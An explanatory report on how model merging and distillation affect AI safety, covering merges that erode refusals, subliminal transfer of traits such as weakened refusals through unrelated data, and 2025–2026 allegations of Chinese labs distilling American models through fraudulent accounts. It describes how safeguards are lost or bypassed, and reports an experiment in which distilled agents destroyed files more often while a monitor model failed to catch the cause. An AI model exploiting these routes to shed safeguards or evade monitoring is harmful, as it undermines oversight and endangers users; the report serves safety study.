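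Choudhary and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical requests into four levels of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks. The first graded 77% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88% of attacks. They then merged the two in equal shares, using four different methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but they graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model.

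The two task vectors hardly opposed each other, but the refuser, which had trained on about 29 times as many examples, had changes four to five times as large in every layer. TIES kept the refuser's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. The larger changes can't fully explain why grading failed, because it still failed under three of the four methods when both copies had trained on the same amount of data. Grading recovered to 20% under DARE-TIES, but refusals fell to 29%.

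The experiment used one pair of very small models, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. It does show that a merge can lose a safeguard even when both parents had safety training. Large changes might also help explain why one bad parent sometimes does so much damage, though these studies didn't test that directly. In any case, a modifier can't rely on the parents' good test results, because *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that pass safety tests individually but become unsafe once merged.

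### Is a public base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues mixed instruction-tuned models back toward the pre-trained models they came from, to undo some of the overconfidence that post-training tends to cause. This worked, and many of the mixtures were also more accurate than either parent, but mixing also made the models less safe. The table gives the models' scores on ToxiGen, where higher means less toxic text, and on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, where higher means the model knows more.

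| Share of the tuned model | Gemma-3-12B: toxicity safety | Gemma-3-12B: hazardous knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B: toxicity safety | Qwen2.5-7B: hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0% (pre-trained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Toxicity safety fell steeply when the pre-trained model made up only 10% of the mixture, while hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. For Gemma, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, peaked when the tuned model made up 40% of the mixture. At that share, the toxicity score was already back to the pre-trained model's level, so someone choosing a mixture for accuracy alone would have picked one of the least safe.

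Hu and colleagues argue that the pre-trained model is a "safety floor". Anyone can already download it, so they reason that a mixture adds no new risk and is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

Their own figures don't quite support the word "inherently". All nine Qwen mixtures scored slightly below the pre-trained model on toxicity safety. All nine Gemma mixtures and six of the Qwen ones scored higher on hazardous knowledge than both parents. None of these gaps exceeds 2.5 points, so they may be noise. But the arithmetic of merging doesn't keep a mixture's behavior between that of its parents, which also explains the gains in accuracy.

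A larger problem is that a mixture can be far more useful than the pre-trained model. Gemma's pre-trained version scored 19% on an instruction-following test, and the tuned version scored 77%. A mixture that was 90% tuned model scored 76%, although it had lost about two thirds of the toxicity safety that tuning had added. Someone seeking harmful help might well prefer that mixture to the pre-trained model.

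The argument is weaker still for a merge of two specialised models. Suppose one firm fine-tunes a public model to find software flaws and trains it to refuse requests to attack other people's systems. Another firm's customer-service fine-tune has lost most of its refusals but has little security skill. A merge could combine the security skill with the weak refusals. The merged model could then help with attacks that neither the base model nor either parent would help with, because the base and customer-service models lack the skill and the security model refuses.

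None of these studies tested such a pair, and the merge might dilute the skill or keep the refusals. But it could plausibly keep the skill without the refusals, since merges can retain much of their parents' skill and a parent that doesn't refuse can weaken the merged model's refusals.

The argument that anyone could have done the same with public models is stronger for a merge than for a fine-tune, because merging needs little data or expertise. But it depends on whether someone would have found the combination, and neither firm had a reason to test its model together with the other's.

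### Merges designed to preserve safety

Merging can also restore safeguards. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* describes MergeAlign, a method that combines a specialised model's task vector with one from safety training. It made versions of Llama 3 specialised in medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss of skill.

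Ma and colleagues tried to prevent merging from damaging a model's safeguards. They compared each base model with a copy altered to stop refusing, to identify which directions of change in the weights affect refusals. Their method, SubSafe-Merge, removes any part of a new task vector that lies along those directions before adding the rest. When they added the non-refusing version of Qwen this way, compliance with fixed requests was 18% instead of 46%, and compliance under attack was 36% instead of 54%. Math performance did not change.

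The method worked only when the damage lay along the directions it had identified. When a different kind of training had removed Qwen's refusals, the method reduced compliance with fixed requests only from 47% to 45%. It also did not repair the mild harm from fine-tuning on Alpaca. On Mistral, it restored the original score on fixed requests but left compliance under attack at 66%, compared with 50% for the unmerged model.

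Zhe and colleagues tested adjusting each parent's share of the merge according to its estimated safety risk. This reduced the success rate of their jailbreaks by only a few percentage points, as might be expected if the weakness comes from a base model common to all the parents.

Merging models for safety can also damage the text they generate. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covers sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three merging methods. It found that merges meant to bring models closer to human preferences could make their text degenerate even when overall scores improved, so a modifier who checks only the scores may miss the damage.

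## How distillation passes abilities from one model to another

In controlled tests of distillation, student models acquired much of their teachers' skill at math and programming. The effect on refusals is harder to predict. Some traits have also passed to students through text that seemed unrelated to those traits.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token from them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, not only the right answer. If option i has score zᵢ, then

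probability of i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all options j)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores for three options are 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at T = 2 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T gives the unlikely options more weight in training, which is useful because their probabilities show which wrong answers resemble the right one. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

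If p is the teacher's probability for each option and q is the student's, both at the same temperature, training minimizes

loss = − (sum of pᵢ × log qᵢ over all options i)

This loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. When the correct answers are known, the developer can take a weighted average of this loss, which comes from the teacher, and the ordinary loss on the correct answer. The teacher's loss is multiplied by the square of the temperature, T², because a high temperature would otherwise shrink its effect.

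Hinton and colleagues tested two networks on handwritten digits. The larger one made 67 errors and the smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the larger one's probabilities, it made 74 errors. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After one correction to how readily it answered "3" overall, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, so it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave for images of other digits.

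This method requires the teacher's probabilities but not its weights. Paid services often hide these probabilities, so in practice the method suits developers who are distilling their own model or an open-weight one.

### Training on the teacher's text

The other main method is to collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student on them. The loss at each position is −log q, where q is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model's answers in place of a person's, and it can be done when the teacher is available only through a paid service. For example, *SWE-Next* (2026) describes fine-tuning a software agent on 3,700 recorded attempts by two closed models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

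The text often includes the teacher's reasoning steps. The answer to a math problem may be a single number, from which the student can learn little about how to solve the problem. A reasoning trace also shows the teacher trying an approach, checking it and correcting mistakes. If a service hides the reasoning, the student's developer has only the final answer and any explanation that comes with it.

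A student trained this way learns only from situations the teacher got into, so it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student make the attempts and the teacher supply probabilities for the tokens the student considered or chose. *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that this improved two software agents on three benchmarks. It also worked when the teacher came from another developer and split text into tokens differently. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a service that returns only text isn't enough.

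### Using the teacher as a grader

In reinforcement learning, the teacher can grade the student's attempts. The student then trains only on text it wrote itself, and the teacher influences it only through the scores. The teacher needs to provide only a written verdict, so this also works when the teacher is accessed through a paid service.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used one model's judgments to train its reasoning model, R1. An earlier model, V3, compared pairs of answers to general questions. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, shuffled the order of the answers, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. It used 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model, which then scored R1's answers. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because with longer use R1 could learn to raise its scores without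 improving.

### How much ability transfers

DeepSeek released six students along with R1 in January 2025. It made them by fine-tuning open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. The table compares four of the students with their teacher, with GPT-4o, and with a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

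| Model | AIME 2024 (competition math) | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

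DeepSeek says the students outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The 7B student solved 55.5% of the AIME problems, while Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a close relative from the previous Qwen generation, solved 7.9%.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is more informative because both 32B models started from the same base. DeepSeek trained one of them with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled model. Distillation also took little compute once the teacher existed. DeepSeek estimates that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 142,000 for training R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero. A later section covers whether the law requires a student's developer to count any of the teacher's compute.

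A student can learn a lot from far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The model solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems, and 57% when the researchers forced it to reason for longer. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800 times as many examples, solved 72.6%. The two projects differed in other ways, but most of the ability apparently came from a small amount of well-chosen text. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the fine-tuning probably helped it make better use of mathematics it had already learned.

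Agent skills transfer too. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes more than 200,000 recorded attempts at software tasks by two open-weight teachers. A student trained on them solved 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. This score includes whatever the student could already do. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) isolates the effect of choosing the examples carefully. Training on 1,800 curated attempts raised students' scores by up to 10.8 points over the usual practice of keeping every successful attempt.

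### Style, substance and the student's own knowledge

Early evidence suggested that distillation from closed models mostly passed on style rather than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's confident tone and layout, and they did no better than before on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving.

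Training a student model on a narrow task worked better than training it on general conversations. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the original 13B model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. The student trained on general conversations scored only 15, while one trained on 6,000 similar factual questions scored 27. Using a stronger base model also helped more than adding conversations.

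The 2025 results overturn the study's pessimistic conclusion about reasoning but fit its other findings. The newer students started from much better base models and trained on worked solutions to the kinds of problems in the tests. Knowledge still seems harder to transfer than method. DeepSeek's smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions, which depend more on knowing facts. A short distillation run is therefore more likely to make a student good at using dangerous knowledge it already has than to supply knowledge it lacks.

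Distillation can also make benchmark gains misleading. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers trained on the GPQA questions passed some of the benefit to every student, even when the students trained only on sequences of numbers. A student's developer may not know that the teacher was trained on the test questions.

### What happens to refusals

Distillation can teach a model to refuse requests if the teacher's text contains refusals. In experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does.

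*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared all six R1 students with the models they came from. The students became worse at identifying risky content and did worse on most measures of refusal, but they gave harmful answers less often overall.

The teacher model, R1, was not good at refusing unsafe requests. In DeepSeek's own tests, it gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts when it ran alone and 4.3% when it ran with external filters. Distillation does not pass those filters on to the student models.

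Students may also copy the form of a careful refusal without the judgment behind it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether the 8B Llama student refused depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached its decision more gradually. Learning by imitation may explain the difference, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Checking only the teacher's final answers can miss problems in its reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined why a model kept giving harmful answers after fine-tuning on distilled reasoning. Some reasoning traces never identified the request as harmful. Others did but still discussed the harmful details, or included a decision to refuse followed by an answer.

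Even a teacher that refuses reliably can add to the risk, as Kaunismaa and colleagues showed with harmless chemistry answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that this works when teacher and student share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between different checkpoints (saved versions) of a single pre-training run, so the two need not be at exactly the same stage of training.

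*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same base can best reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it love cats. When the researchers reversed the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the effect disappeared. Models with a different base represent concepts differently, so the same numbers don't push them toward cats.

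The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training. The effect also depended on context. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

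A fondness for wolves is harmless, but weak refusals can spread in a similar way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers by varying amounts. They trained copies of the original models on the teachers' answers to harmless questions, along with control students that learned from the unweakened teachers. They then tested everything on 100 harmful requests and calculated

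transfer ratio = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance)

With the strongest weakening, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher's compliance rose from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60% of requests, compared with 6% for the control student. That 54-point difference is 0.61 times the teacher's 88-point rise. The effect took more weakening to appear in Llama-2-7B, whose student complied with only 5% of requests when the teacher complied with 45%, but with 25% when the teacher reached 94%. The students were trained with LoRA, so full training might give different results.

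Habits of AI agents can pass through filtered data too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to favor deleting files and accounts. They had it write plans for safe tasks, discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. They also trained a control student, whose teacher had learned to use reversible actions. All three models then worked on ambiguous tasks in a simulated system where their commands took effect.

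| Model | Episodes that ended with something permanently destroyed |
|---|---|
| Original Llama | 6.4% |
| Control student | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 33.9% |

A second AI model that checked the plans for hints of deletion found almost nothing to remove, and removing it did not reduce the effect. The students usually obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. Results varied widely between training runs. In a simpler test that recorded only the first action, the student chose a destructive one in 8.8% of trials in the lowest run and 59.8% in the highest. The average effect was smaller when the student was a Qwen model, and one of its three runs fell below the original Qwen's rate. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the habit. One possibility is the filter itself, since which plans it keeps may reveal something about the teacher.

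A model can pick up a trait even from a grader's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write made-up words or numbers, and a judge model with a favorite animal scored them. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the student's preferences shifted measurably toward the judge's animal. The shift was tiny, typically a change of about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

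A company that distills a closed model into an unrelated open-weight one probably faces little risk from subliminal learning, though the teacher's visible mistakes and biases can still pass to the student. The risk is greater for a modifier who trains one fine-tune of a public model on the outputs of another. Inspecting the text isn't enough in that case, so the modifier has to test the student's behavior. The modifier may not know the two models are related, because a firm can build a closed service on an open-weight model without saying which one it used.

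## Claims that distillation spread frontier reasoning to other firms

Since early 2025, American AI companies and US officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models without permission. There is fairly good evidence that some of these developers collected outputs in bulk, although nearly all of it comes from the accusing companies. There is much less evidence about how much this improved the Chinese developers' models.

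A company that runs a closed model can see the requests it receives and the answers it returns. It has to infer who was behind the requests, and it usually can't see whether the answers were used to train another model. It cannot see how good that model would have been without them.

### The first accusations, January 2025 to February 2026

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Security researchers at Microsoft had reportedly seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. The claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on that data was an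 inference.

In a memo on February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and written code to collect outputs for distillation. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI also complained that other Chinese developers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. That phrase describes a possible use of the outputs, and OpenAI may not have seen anyone use them that way.

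Google made a similar complaint at about the same time. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 requests. Google called this theft of intellectual property and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

The first detailed figures came on February 23, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three firms had used services that resell access. Their requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use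 of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, as a teacher model can do in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, which it based on matching IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust.

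The MiniMax case comes closest to connecting the traffic with a training run. Anthropic detected the traffic before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. This is hard to explain as ordinary use, but it doesn't show how much the traffic improved the finished model.

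None of the three firms had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Much of the early reaction concerned double standards. Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). That history may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether its allegations are true.

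### Government accusations and larger numbers

The US government also made this accusation in April 2026. ASIS International reported that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models".

On June 10 Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the alleged extraction involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told the senators that the campaign would bring Chinese companies advanced cyberattack capabilities sooner and would help China's military.

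In July the argument turned to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers rejected American charges of intellectual property theft, citing a lack of evidence and, in some cases, the model's technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, because a firm can design a better network and then train it on another company's outputs.

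The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory of September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), comes closest to an official finding. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also made the strongest claim so far about the results, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' strategy. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

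China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The accusers largely agree about the technique. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) explains that American officials and executives object instead to the volume and targeting of the campaigns. The ministry's general defense of distillation does not address whether particular firms used fraudulent accounts.

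Anthropic published its fullest account the same month, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese firms: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of Qwen. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. If so, some people's judgments of these firms' models were based on Claude's answers.

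OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt in July to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by the time OpenAI stopped the activity on July 28. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all of it was related. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons.

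### Whether the volumes were large enough

Controlled experiments give some idea of how many examples a developer needs for distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains in math from 1,000 worked solutions, and DeepSeek trained its six distilled R1 models on 800,000 samples. The table compares Anthropic's counts with DeepSeek's.

| Accused firm | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of 800,000 |
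|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | over 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | over 13 million | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | over 28.8 million | 36 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 189 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 29 |
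| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 15 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't be added together. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, says that such counts are allegations by the company concerned and that nobody has independently verified them.

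Exchanges also don't correspond one-to-one with training examples, because an AI agent working on a software problem may call the model dozens of times. If one attempt took 50 exchanges, Moonshot's first 3.4 million exchanges would amount to 68,000 attempts. Some exchanges produced nothing to imitate. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its traffic during one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. Some of the forwarded requests may only have served customers.

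Even after generous deductions, most of these totals are well above the amounts that made a difference in experiments. Sixty-eight thousand attempts is far more than the 1,800 curated ones that improved software agents in *From Patches to Trajectories*. The argument from volume is weakest for DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges. R1's reward model used at least 264,000 judgments by DeepSeek's own V3, and Claude could have supplied only part of that number. But 150,000 well-chosen reasoning examples would have been plenty for fine-tuning.

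The exchanges were too few to have supplied most of a model's general knowledge. If each contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the 15 trillion on which Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1. Distillation on this scale would mainly affect post-training, where a model learns to reason at length and to work as an agent. The campaigns reportedly targeted those skills.

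### Whether the outputs explain the ability

A developer can have enough distilled data to benefit from it without owing its model's abilities to that data, as R1 shows. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period ended. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the later American models may have contributed to the updates, but they can't have contributed to the original R1, which caused such alarm in January.

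GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before then, but they were poor teachers of advanced reasoning. A student can't reach R1's 79.8% on the AIME competition problems just by imitating GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. The older models could have helped in other ways, such as with writing, general question answering or grading. The skills that the NSA, CISA and FBI list for DeepSeek are mostly of this kind, such as legal tasks and professional writing, and don't include competition math. The agencies don't list OpenAI's o1, which would have been a far better teacher, though their list may be incomplete.

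DeepSeek's paper on R1 offers another explanation, attributing the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen 32B suggests that reinforcement learning alone can produce a good deal of reasoning skill. But a developer can leave things out of a paper, and a base model's training data may include outputs from other companies' models, which are common on the web. The public evidence only weakly supports the claim that distillation produced the original R1.

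The case is stronger for the models that Chinese firms released in 2026. The reported volumes are much larger, the teacher models were better at reasoning, and several of the firms allegedly collected the reasoning itself as well as the answers. If Anthropic is right, the firms also replaced accounts as fast as it banned them and switched to new models within a day. This suggests that their engineers thought the outputs were valuable.

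Some specific claims are still hard to check. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed targeted its Opus models, and it describes only one attempt to distill Fable, which Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have unpublished evidence from Anthropic or evidence from other sources.

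Benchmark data can't settle the matter either because, as SCSP warns, they can't separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation. SCSP plots the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. The growth during 2025 is hard to explain if distillation was the main force closing the gap, since the agencies say the campaigns were spreading to more firms at the time. But there could be a delay between collecting outputs and releasing a model, and the gap might have grown more without distillation.

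The accusers do not quantify how much distillation contributed to the Chinese labs' progress. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for their progress. Just Security concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The agencies' word "core" is therefore a judgment, and the scale of the campaigns does little to support it, since a firm might send millions of requests simply because they are cheap compared with the rest of its research.

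A single percentage for distillation's contribution might not mean much anyway, because distillation and reinforcement learning work together. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. Suppose a few thousand distilled examples raise a model's success rate from zero to one in eight, and reinforcement learning then raises it to four in five. Distillation would account for almost none of the data or compute, but without it the model would have had no successes to learn from until the developer found another way to produce them.

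I think distillation probably made some of the 2026 models noticeably better at coding and agent work, and saved their developers time. It is unclear whether those developers would otherwise be months behind or only weeks.

### What evidence would decide it

The accused firms could settle most of this themselves. Their training records would show which examples came from which teacher model and at what stage of training they were used. The best test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the American models' outputs, and compare the results. A firm that had relied on its own methods could use this test to rebut the accusation, though a full-size run would be expensive and outsiders would have to trust the firm's records.

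The accusers could run a similar test by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a sample of the exchanges and measuring the gain. Anthropic presumably has records of many of them, since it describes their contents. It says its own research found that fewer exchanges than these firms collected can deliver "significant uplift", but it gives no scores and does not name the student model. If it published both, other researchers could check the claim. Such a test would only estimate what the accused firms gained, because a firm with a strong post-training program of its own would gain less than one starting from scratch.

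The agencies' view would also gain support if a lab lost its supply of outputs and its next models fell further behind specifically in the skills those outputs had covered. This test requires an effective ban, and so far the bans have not fully cut off access. Statistical comparisons of two models' outputs can suggest that one learned from the other, but they are little help in estimating how much it learned.

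### Who can answer for the student

Distillation creates a safety problem regardless of how much student models gain from it, though disputes about credit and theft can obscure this. Anthropic tested Claude but not the student models that other firms trained on Claude's outputs. It has no access to a student's weights, so it can't rerun its tests on the student, repair it or take it off the market. Closing an account stops new outputs but doesn't affect those already collected.

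Anthropic argues that its safeguards do not transfer to student models distilled from Claude. This is certainly true of filters and account checks, but less certain of refusals, which a student can learn from its teacher's text. The student's developer also decides which habits to keep, so the student's refusals may reflect that developer's priorities more than Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

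Anthropic also reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. It attributes this to the general usefulness of reasoning. The result agrees with Kaunismaa and colleagues' findings about chemistry, and it means that evaluators have to test the student to judge its risk, because they can't judge it by reading what the teacher wrote.

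The developer of a teacher model may not know that a student model exists. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. A company that buys transcripts this way does not need an Anthropic account. In MiniMax's case, by contrast, Anthropic knew about the student before its release but could only observe it. When a student has a dozen teachers from four companies, as the agencies say of DeepSeek's models, it would be hard to say which of those companies should be concerned about it.

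That leaves the student's developer as the only party able to test and fix the model. The accusations may make that developer less open about how it trained the model. A firm facing sanctions for distilling Claude has a strong reason to leave Claude out of its model card, and anyone who later builds on the model is then not warned where its behavior came from. The firm can still publish safety tests without naming a teacher, so a rule that required testing regardless of a model's origins would avoid this problem.

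### Bans, shared intelligence and government pressure

The responses so far try to prevent or punish distillation. They would not oblige anyone to assess a student that already exists.

Companies first responded by banning accounts. After Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, it saw Alibaba's traffic move quickly to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against all of that organization's accounts together, and it can require users to prove their identity. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the flaw behind the July campaign.

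Both companies also limit what a distiller can learn, chiefly by hiding the model's full reasoning. This deprives honest customers and researchers of a way to check how the model reached its answer. It can also lead distillers to switch to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

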